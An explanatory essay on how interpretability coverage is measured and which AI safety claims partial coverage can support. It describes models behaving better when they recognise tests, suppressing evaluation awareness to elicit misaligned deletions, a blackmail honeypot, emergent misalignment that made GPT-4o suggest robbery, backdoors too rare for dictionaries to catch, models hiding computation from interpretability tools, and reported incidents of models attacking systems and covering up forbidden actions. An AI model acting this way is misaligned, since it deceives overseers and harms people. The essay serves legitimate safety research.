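# Safety claims that partial mechanistic coverage can and cannot support

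## What researchers can see inside a network, and how coverage is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes internally, whereas most testing looks only at its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training adjusts the network's billions of numbers, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers do. So far they can explain some of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Anyone basing a safety claim on this work therefore needs to know its coverage, meaning the share of the network's features, computation or inputs that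 the analysis has explained. Researchers measure coverage in several ways, which give very different results.

### Features, dictionaries and circuits

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use as input. These lists contain whatever the model has computed about the text so far, but nobody can interpret them just by looking.

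Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, finishes a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "starving rabbit". The researchers found that the model already represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it began the second line, which suggests that it had possible rhymes ready before it reached the last word.

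Inside networks, researchers have found features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. The activations are a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and "more rabbit" moves the point in a particular direction. Networks seem to have far more features than dimensions. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of directions almost at right angles to one another, and their slight overlaps cause little interference as long as few features are active at once. This makes the network harder to study, because a single neuron then takes part in many unrelated features.

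A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for pulling these directions apart. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of unit $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it activates, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards keeping $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and penalises having many units active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million units, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a given token. These units, called dictionary features, approximate the network's own features, but the training objective does not ensure that any one of them matches.

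A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a specific computation. To find circuits, Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE with 30 million dictionary features, which imitates part of the network's processing instead of only rewriting its activations. They then traced which features influenced which others. In the couplet, features for the sound of "it" activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit", which made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line. Because the trace runs through the imitation, it is a hypothesis about the real model. Wherever the imitation differs from the model, the researchers insert an "error node" to represent the missing part, which they cannot interpret.

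Researchers can test such a hypothesis by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and seeing what changes. The team went beyond removal by driving the "rabbit" and "habit" features to negative values and switching on a "green" feature taken from another poem. This changed the likely last word only when they did it at the line break.

A probe, which takes fewer resources, is a simple classifier trained to read one chosen property from the activations. Researchers could collect activations at the line break in thousands of couplets and train a probe to predict the coming rhyme word. Success would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also only test for a property that someone has already thought to look for.

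### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without needing a question in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two together, the reconstructor by regression on the squared error and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

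Starting from plain copies of the language model does not work, because the model has never been given a mid-layer activation in place of a word and outputs nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets, the verbaliser is trained to produce each summary from the snippet's last activation, and the reconstructor is trained to produce the activation from the summary. In early runs without this step, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. This was possible because the objective rewards only how well activations can be recovered, not whether the descriptions are readable or true.

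When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the same couplet, the descriptions at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team edited one description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the real activation. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though it succeeded only about half the time. The descriptions also referred to lines of verse that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and distrusting specific details, and Anthropic has used the method in this way in audits before release.

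### The hope of a complete list

If a method could find every feature in a network, researchers could make a very strong safety argument by checking that none of them is dangerous. This hope is called enumerative safety, and it is appealing because the check would catch dangers no tester had thought of. Researchers could not simply look for a deception feature, because any model that can follow the plot of a spy novel must represent deception somehow. They would have to show, for example, that the deception features take no part in the circuits that determine what the model tells its users, which requires knowing how the features are connected as well as having the complete list. The argument also requires that a network's activity breaks down into such a list, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, point to earlier arguments that some of the structure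 in models resists this.

How far current tools are from a complete list depends on the measure.

### Five measures and their values

**Variance explained** compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported explaining at least 65% of the variance on Claude 3 Sonnet. The natural language autoencoders of May 2026 reach 60 to 80% on newer Claude models. Some reported figures are far higher, but Delisle and Tan show why they deserve suspicion. In many models a few enormous values, which depend little on what the text is about, put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, so its reported error is low even when it reproduces the rest poorly. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance,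 the reported error is only about $(1-w)$ times the error on everything else. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, an error roughly 890 times the reported one. Retraining with the direction removed cut the remaining error by about a third, which still left more than a fifth unexplained. The distortion is much milder elsewhere (about a factor of two in Gemma Scope 2, a published set of dictionaries), so variance figures from different models cannot be compared without knowing $w$ for each.

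Delisle and Tan report that Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activations predicts much of the remaining error, which suggests that the error includes structure the dictionary failed to capture, not just noise. A bigger dictionary may not eliminate this error. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) fitted curves of error against dictionary size and got substantially better fits when they included a term that never shrinks to zero.

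**Loss recovered** measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. Loss is the penalty for predicting the next token badly. The score is 100% if the replacement does no harm, and 0% if it does as much harm as setting the activations to zero. For a 16-million-unit dictionary on GPT-4 in June 2024, Gao and colleagues measured 98.2%. They put that number in a footnote, which is reasonable because zeroing the activations damages a model so badly that even a poor substitute scores well. They preferred to measure the amount of pretraining compute that would give an equally good model. GPT-4 with the SAE inserted performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Delisle and Tan report the rise in loss directly, without the zero baseline, and removing the dominant direction before training lowered that rise by up to 44%.

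**The share of dictionary features with a reliable label** depends on whether the total includes units that never fire. In the 34-million-unit dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% of the units never fired over ten million tokens, so in May 2024 at most about 35% could have been labeled from examples in a sample of that size. For the units that do fire, researchers usually have a language model write a description and then score how well the description predicts where the unit fires. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.90 for ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The score measures the quality of the descriptions, so it does not mean that 90% of units have correct labels. A control version with part of the dictionary held at or near random values scored 0.87. The control that came closest was not wholly random, since a direction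 held at a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a sizeable learned component. Even so, the narrow gap makes the score weak evidence that the SAE has found the network's own features.

Labels also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores high under a common scoring method because it covers every case where the unit fires, and the method barely penalizes it for also covering many cases where the unit doesn't.

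To measure **the share of known concepts that have a dictionary feature**, a researcher lists things the model demonstrably knows and looks for a feature for each one. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had features for only about 60% of them. The model can still know a borough that has no feature of its own, since it may combine several features to pick it out, but someone reading through the dictionary would not find that borough.

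Nobody has a true list of a real model's features to compare against, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely, as in real text. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The artificial features were random directions in a 100-dimensional space, which is a crude stand-in for a language model. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but uneven frequencies are more realistic.

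**The share of prompts whose circuit could be traced** comes closest to measuring what people mean by understanding a behaviour. In March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues put it at about a quarter of the prompts they had tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They counted a trace as successful if they judged that it gave "satisfying insight", and they add that even the successful traces capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Some traces fail because the method takes the model's attention patterns (which earlier words it draws on at each step) as given, although on many prompts the reason for the pattern is the interesting part. Later work has begun to explain these patterns. The team found planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems they looked at, and could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or the tool had missed the planning.

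"Coverage" also has other meanings. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) uses it for how often a judging model picks one set of features over another as a complete description of a conversational turn. That does not measure how much of the network researchers have explained.

### Why no single percentage will do

These five figures have different denominators: squared distance in activation space, predictive loss, units in a dictionary, items on a list that somebody wrote, and prompts that somebody tried. They can't be converted into one another. In the artificial test above, 71% on one measure went with 7% on another. Multiplying the figures doesn't measure overall understanding either. If a dictionary explains 65% of the variance and 90% of its units have good labels, we can't conclude that anyone understands 58% of the model, because the unlabelled tenth might carry most of the variance,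 or might be the tenth that matters for safety. The figures also depend on the layer and dictionary studied. Templeton's team analysed one layer out of many, and a second dictionary trained on the same activations would contain a partly different set of units.

Gao and colleagues tried one legitimate way of combining two of the measures. They replaced the real unit activations with the values that the labels predicted, then measured the model's loss to see how much performance survives when only what the labels explain is kept. On GPT-2 small, a far smaller and older model, the labels captured more than simple statistics of word pairs would. The result is still an average over ordinary text.

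Average measures of coverage can hide rare mechanisms that matter for safety. Suppose a dangerous mechanism is active on one token in ten million, and the SAE fails completely on those tokens, missing as much variance as a typical token contains. Variance explained then drops by one part in ten million, and average loss would barely change either. Training makes this worse because the objective rewards an SAE very little for devoting a unit to anything rare. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have its own unit once its frequency reached very roughly one over the number of live units. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live units, while the largest of these dictionaries had about 12 million. A backdoor (a hidden response to some trigger phrase) can be even rarer by design. Combinations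 of more common units might still carry the information, but then no single unit's label would reveal it.

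## Wording the claim: which statements need coverage and which do not

Low coverage weakens some safety claims but not others. Suppose a company about to release a coding assistant worries that it sometimes inserts security holes into the programs it writes. If researchers trace one such hole to a circuit, the company knows that the circuit exists, however much of the network remains unread. If they search and find nothing, the company learns much less, because a circuit may lie in an unread part of the network, or researchers may have read it and mistaken it for something harmless. The first step is therefore to write the claim precisely enough that a reader can tell what evidence would support it.

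### Five forms of claim

One verified finding is enough to establish an existence claim, such as "the assistant contains a mechanism that inserts security holes". Verification can be difficult because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a feature with a coherent human description may play no part in the model's later computation, and a circuit that produces the behaviour on the test examples may leave out backup routes and edge cases. An existence claim is also safer if it doesn't include a full account of how the mechanism works. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained the algorithm small networks learn for group operations (a family of mathematical operations that includes adding hours on a clock face). A year later another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third team then found both incomplete. These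 revisions gave no reason to doubt that the networks contained some mechanism for the task.

A prevalence claim gives an upper limit on the fraction of a defined population that is unsafe, such as "at most one in 10,000 of the features in this dictionary is unsafe". It needs a random sample from that population and a reliable way to judge each sampled feature. This example covers only the dictionary, which may lack some of the network's features. It also allows for many unsafe features if the dictionary is large, since one in 10,000 of 12 million live units is 1,200.

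The company may instead want to claim that a particular mechanism is absent, such as "the assistant contains no circuit that inserts security holes when the prompt names a certain customer". Naming the mechanism helps a lot because researchers can train the same fault into copies of the model and count how often their search finds it. This estimates the search's sensitivity, the probability that it finds such a mechanism if one is present. The claim still depends on how much of the real model the search covered.

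Some claims are only about outputs. One example is the behavioural bound "On these inputs, the assistant reveals a password in at most one reply in a million." Researchers can support this claim without explaining most of the network if they can limit how much the unexplained part could change the output. They need no interpretability at all if a model only ever receives one of 10,000 possible forms and always gives the same answer to the same form, because they can test all 10,000. A coding assistant has far too many possible prompts for this.

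The broadest claim is that the assistant contains no dangerous mechanism of any kind, which enumerative safety was meant to establish. Even with a complete list of its mechanisms, researchers would have to recognise dangers that nobody had foreseen. They cannot measure how reliably they would do so, because nobody can plant a test fault of a kind that nobody has imagined.

The table shows what happens to each claim as coverage falls. Coverage is the share of features that researchers understand. The figures are based on two generous assumptions, that the understood features are a random sample of all features and that researchers recognise every dangerous feature in that sample as dangerous.

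| Claim | Evidence it needs | 99% coverage | 50% coverage | 5% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanism exists | One finding, verified in the network itself | Stands | Stands | Stands, though researchers needed luck to find it |
| At most a share *p* of a population is unsafe | A random sample and a reliable judgement of each item | Strong if the sample is random; if not, up to 1% could be unsafe | Strong if random; if not, up to 50% | Still strong if random and the population is large; if not, up to 95% |
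| A named mechanism is absent | A search with known sensitivity to that mechanism | A one-feature mechanism escapes 1% of the time | Escapes 50% of the time | Escapes 95% of the time |
| Behaviour stays within a bound on stated inputs | A limit on what the unexplained part can do, or a run of every input | A useful bound is possible if the rest has little effect | The bound is usually loose | The bound is usually too loose to use, unless researchers can run every input |
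| No dangerous mechanism of any kind exists | Complete understanding, and recognition of unforeseen dangers | If the network began with 20 dangerous features and researchers removed all they found, at least one remains 18% of the time | At least one almost certainly remains | At least one almost certainly remains |

The prevalence row looks odd because the size of a random sample matters much more than the share of the population it covers. Five per cent of a million-feature dictionary is 50,000 features, which is a very large sample. But researchers who chose those features because they were easy to understand could infer almost nothing from them about the other 950,000.

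Readers can easily mistake a report of what a search found for a claim about the whole model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports "we found no deception circuit." That is true of the search, but many readers would conclude that the model has no such circuit, when one could easily lie in the other 70%. The survey recommends stating the fraction examined and the tools used, and wording the result to match. A team might write that it found no deception circuit among the tenth of components with the highest estimated influence on the output. Anyone can check that statement, and it leaves open what the other nine tenths contain.

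Two networks can compute the same output in different ways, so Barez and colleagues conclude that failing to find a deception circuit in an imitation of a model, such as a sparse autoencoder, does not show that the original lacks one. A team that searched only the imitation should say so in its claim.

### How quickly a danger escapes

The table's row on named mechanisms assumed that a single feature gives the danger away. Often there are several chances to notice it. If researchers understand a random share $c$ of a network's features, each dangerous feature goes unread with probability $1-c$. If the network contains $k$ dangerous features, each recognisable by itself, then all of them escape with probability

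$$P(\text{all escape}) = (1-c)^k$$

Partial coverage can look so reassuring because a harmful mechanism may have several parts, any one of which would alert a reader. At 90% coverage, a single dangerous feature is missed one time in ten, but five are all missed only one time in 100,000. For a five-part mechanism of this kind, 90% coverage is almost as good as complete coverage.

The parts may be harmless on their own, though. A circuit that inserts a security hole for one customer might combine five ordinary features, including one for the customer's name, one for login code and one for an outdated encryption method. A reader who has seen only four of them has no reason for alarm. If recognizing the circuit requires all five, the probability of recognizing it is $c^5$, which is only 59% at 90% coverage. If the five features form a chain, the reader must also understand the four links between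 them, and the probability of understanding all nine is 39% at 90% coverage of both features and links.

| Share of features understood | Escapes if any one of five parts gives it away | Escapes if a reader needs three of the five | Escapes if a reader needs all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.00000001% | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 50% | 97% |
| 5% | 77% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

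We therefore can't convert a coverage figure into a probability of escape without specifying how a reader would recognise the mechanism. At 90% coverage, the probabilities at the two extremes differ by a factor of about 40,000.

Reviewers can also understand a feature without noticing that it is dangerous. If they notice the danger in only half of the dangerous features they understand, $c$ in the formula falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the probability that they miss all five separately recognisable features rises from 0.001% to 5%.

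The formula also shows why finding and removing dangerous features can be a poor basis for claiming that none remain. Suppose a network contains 20 dangerous features, and researchers who understand 90% of its features remove every dangerous feature they find. They are practically certain to find at least one, so they can establish that the model had a problem. But they find all 20 only 12% of the time, and on average they miss two.

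### Why real coverage is not random

These calculations treat the understood features as a random sample. In practice, researchers understand the features that are easy for their tools to find and easy to describe. Sparse autoencoders find frequent features more easily, as Korznikov and colleagues showed in an artificial test. Automatic labelling needs examples of a feature firing, so rare features get poor labels or none. A label also has to be a phrase that a person or a language model would think of, but some features may track a step in the model's own processing that has no everyday name.

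Suppose a network has a million features, 900,000 common and 100,000 rare. Researchers understand 895,000 of the common features and 5,000 of the rare ones, so they can truthfully report 90% coverage, but their coverage of rare features is 5%. Suppose also that a harmful mechanism consists of five rare features, and that understanding any one of them is enough to detect it. The researchers would miss the mechanism 77% of the time. Calculating from the overall 90% figure would give a miss rate of 0.001%, which is too low by a factor of 77,000.

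The formula also requires that parts go unread independently of one another. The five parts of a backdoor may all respond to the same unusual trigger, so a dictionary trained on text without that trigger would probably miss all of them. In the extreme case, where researchers see either all five parts or none, they are no more likely to detect a mechanism with five parts than one with a single part, and at 90% coverage they miss it 10% of the time.

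Researchers can choose what to read by how relevant it looks rather than how easy it is to read. In another hypothetical from Barez and colleagues, a safety team examines the 1,000 dictionary features that look most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that contributes to deceptive behaviour and concludes that the model has become safer. Choosing features this way makes sense for an existence claim, where the aim is to find any problem quickly. It can't support a prevalence claim, because the 1,000 features are not a random sample. It supports an absence claim only if the features that contribute to deception look relevant. Features with harmless descriptions can also influence deceptive behaviour, and the team would have skipped them.

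Uneven coverage might sometimes help. Sustained deception is a complicated skill, and a model that used it regularly might build it from common, well-organised features, which researchers understand best. This is plausible for some dangers, but it doesn't apply to a backdoor that fires once in a billion tokens. Barez and colleagues also suggest that if developers deploy or publish their methods, capable models may learn to spread a computation over many components or hide it in forms that are hard to interpret with those methods. Such a mechanism would then most likely be in the part of the model that researchers had not explained.

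### What researchers hope to claim

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for something like a brain scan for AI models, a check-up that is highly likely to identify many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He says Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bets strongly that the field will have a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. He mainly argues that behaviour is poor evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would behave well when watched. He also cites an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively.

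The target is a claim about a method's average sensitivity across problems. A scan could detect most problems and still miss a whole class of them every time, so a clean result would not support the claim that a given model has no problems. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei suggests that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Saying that all jailbreaks are blocked is a general absence claim, and supporting it takes far more than a tool that detects most problems.

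Amodei writes that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put coverage at about 3%. That estimate is probably too high, because the 30 million figure seems to refer to the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained. Counting only its roughly 12 million live units would lower the share to 1.2%.

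The main objection to the brain-scan hope is that internal evidence can mislead just as behaviour can, because it has gaps such as reconstruction errors and wrong labels. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules alongside their tidier mechanisms. On this view, interpretability is much more promising for showing that a model is misaligned than for showing that it is not, and nobody knows whether the second task would take 90% coverage, 99% or 99.99%. The arithmetic above supports this view, because the coverage needed depends on how many parts a reader must see and which features remain unread. Interpretability can still add to other evidence. If behavioural tests miss a certain problem 10% of the time and an internal search misses it half the time, the two together miss it 5% of the time if their errors are independent, but the internal search adds nothing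 if both fail on the same rare trigger.

If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, leaving out any deception circuit in the remaining 0.1%. The safety claim would then be about the extracted model, and the company deploying it would no longer have to show that the original was clean. This works only if "understood" has a strict meaning. A dictionary's output includes the exact strength of every active unit, and those numbers may contain information that the labels leave out. The units may also mean something slightly different from their labels. And a model assembled from thousands of small rules, each sensible by itself, could still behave in ways nobody foresaw.

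The reply is also far from practical use. When Gao and colleagues inserted a dictionary into GPT-4, the model performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Their test kept the exact feature strengths, so it did not even require the labels to be right.

Some newer work argues that coverage could rise quickly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata attributes the tangled neurons in a well-known early image model to ordinary design faults and weak tools rather than superposition. He reports that nearly all last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in models with improved designs, and that people can now understand most neurons in language models of up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, calls this a working hypothesis. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, quotes his preliminary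 estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. It adds that this estimate is not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%.

If the estimate holds up, it would help prevalence claims most, because researchers could count and sample the network's own neurons without relying on an imitation. It would help absence claims less, because knowing a neuron's main function doesn't reveal what it does in combination with others. At 90% coverage, a mechanism that can be identified only from all five of its parts would be missed 41% of the time. There may also be a limit to how much of a network anyone can read. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, another response to Cammarata, quotes Chris Olah, a founder of the field and of Anthropic, as saying that much of the neural network universe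 may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the kind of research that a general absence claim would require. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's earlier agenda aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. By December 2026, the team had turned to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were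 not allowed to take.

These reasons of urgency favour questions that partial coverage can answer, though they don't show that full understanding is impossible. One correct alarm from a monitor that reads activations is enough to expose a problem, but the absence of alarms is reassuring only if the monitor would have caught a problem had there been one. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a particular server has to find the mechanism behind that attack, but can leave most of the network unexamined.

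## Showing that a dangerous mechanism exists

Suppose researchers at the coding-assistant company find a candidate mechanism, a dictionary feature that fires when the assistant writes login code for a certain customer, and security holes tend to follow. If the feature causes the holes, low coverage doesn't weaken the claim that a dangerous mechanism exists. But the part of the network they haven't interpreted could still hide the mechanism's effect, for instance if another circuit usually repairs the code before the assistant outputs it. The claim should therefore state whether the mechanism affects the unmodified model or has an effect only when researchers amplify it.

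The finding may be wrong, though. If each of the 12 million live units in a large dictionary had a one-in-a-thousand chance of correlating with the security holes by chance, about 12,000 of them would.

### Checking a candidate

1. Find it. Researchers compare inputs where the behaviour occurs with inputs where it doesn't, or two versions of a model, and rank features by how much their activity differs. This discards features that have no connection with the behaviour, but leaves every coincidence in place.
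2. Look at what activates it beyond its top examples. That means weak activations, other kinds of text, and inputs where the label predicts that the feature will fire. The company might learn that its feature fires on login code for every customer. This step rules out labels that fit only the most extreme cases.
3. Intervene on it in the real model, and do the same with random directions of equal size. Strengthening the feature should produce more security holes and suppressing it fewer. This rules out a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour, and the random directions rule out the possibility that any push of that size would have done the same.
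4. Confirm it by a method with different weaknesses, such as a probe, a rewritten prompt, a search of the training data or a second dictionary. This rules out an artefact of the first tool.
5. Test it on fresh inputs, chosen after the hypothesis is fixed. This rules out a result that holds only on the prompts used to find it.

The number of random directions in step 3 matters because a candidate that is no different from a random direction still has a one in 11 chance of beating ten of them. It takes 99 random directions to reduce that chance to 1%. Trying many candidates makes a chance win more likely. With 14 worthless candidates and ten random directions, the strongest of the 24 will be one of the candidates 58% of the time. Researchers who report the best of many candidates should test it again from scratch.

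Step 4 can change the answer even for very simple features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined features that fire on a single word. Deleting one significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven pairings of model and dictionary. How well the word then recovered depended on who had trained the dictionary. With one published family of dictionaries, the word returned to within a factor of two of its old rank 96 to 98% of the time. On the same base model, features from two other families were much harder to replace. A team using only one family would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about how much the model needs such features.

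### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company's testers noticed that the model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and that it rarely misbehaved in those cases. They wanted to know whether evaluation awareness was affecting its behaviour. Evaluation awareness is the model's internal recognition of a test, whether or not it mentions one.

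Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* explains how the researchers chose their candidates. They compared an early training snapshot with the final model and looked for features whose activity had risen most on tests of misbehaviour. They picked four of these, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". Feature activity had hardly changed on text resembling the pretraining data. They added six features found by less systematic means, and four directions made by subtracting the model's activations on one sentence from those on its opposite, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

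They then suppressed each of the 14 directions in turn, at every token, on 100 honeypot prompts. A honeypot is a staged opportunity to misbehave, such as a chance to delete evidence while nobody is logging actions. The unmodified model remarked on the test more than 80% of the time and took no misaligned action on any prompt. Suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced the remarks. Suppressing some of them also produced misaligned actions, on 8 to 9% of prompts at most, though for most directions the rate was 1 to 5% or zero. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random dictionary features of the same size as the ten chosen ones. This reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions.

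The control is good evidence that a strong push alone doesn't make the model misbehave, but it covers only the dictionary features. The random features were not matched in size to the four directions made from sentences. One of those four, the "testing" direction, was used in the card's most striking example. The unmodified model never mentioned a test and refused to delete incriminating files, but it deleted them when this direction was suppressed. This suggests that silent awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the altered model also stopped reasoning aloud about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may have impaired its reasoning. The researchers also tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbled text, so the 8 to 9% figure shows how large an effect suppression can have but is little evidence of how much awareness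 normally matters.

Results on fresh inputs were mixed. Suppressing several of the directions made the model behave worse in longer automated audits, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. Misaligned actions rose from zero to one or a few on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero on a set about financial crimes.

The researchers also tested whether the features' natural activity, without intervention, predicted misbehaviour. They ran an earlier snapshot ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. Among runs where the model hadn't mentioned a test, the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has test-related representations that restrain misbehaviour in some staged scenarios, but not the claim that it behaves well only because it suspects someone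 is watching. Even in the most effective experiment on the honeypots, it misbehaved less than the unmodified Claude Sonnet 4, at about 11%. Anthropic also points out that recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles, without any strategic deception, or that the directions might mix test recognition with ethics.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders to look for the same kind of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, when the model didn't mention it. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and has the chance to blackmail him. The model declined without voicing any suspicion, but the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

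To measure this systematically, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge 97% of the time.

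The researchers applied this measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. In 10 of them, it counted more than 5% of transcripts as aware, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail evaluation. For comparison, the researchers also applied the measure to 50 ordinary sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It flagged two (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

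The any-of-50 rule makes false alarms a serious worry. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, 78% of innocuous transcripts would count as aware. The coding sessions show that false alarms must be far rarer than that on ordinary work, at most around one description in 1,200. But the 2 out of 50 result comes from a small sample and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just over the 5% line isn't clearly above the background.

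Nobody can observe what the model really believes, so the researchers checked the measure by changing things that should change those beliefs. They compared tests with real use. They also steered the model with a direction made from two prompts, one saying that it is being tested and a matched control. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards "testing" raised measured awareness and steering away lowered it, even on exam-style questions where the model never mentions tests. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

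This is convincing evidence that the mechanism exists, because the steering direction came from a different method and the measure moved in the expected direction each time. It doesn't give a reliable rate. In the blackmail evaluation, the measure found less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because the 50 tokens examined, out of several thousand, often weren't in the relevant sentence. Even tokens right beside an explicit mention of testing produced descriptions that left it out.

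The experiment also doesn't show that the awareness changed what Opus 4.6 did. A separate toy test shows that descriptions can capture something that affects behaviour. When the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers even though the user had asked for an odd one, and it never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, as they had for the couplet. This produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. The behaviour was fragile, and they could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

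Later models seem to have gone further in the same direction. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

The strongest causal evidence of this kind concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it malicious in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, using about 6,000 examples per dataset. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

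The team had a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o. They ran 44 test prompts through the models before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these features, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. This identified the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

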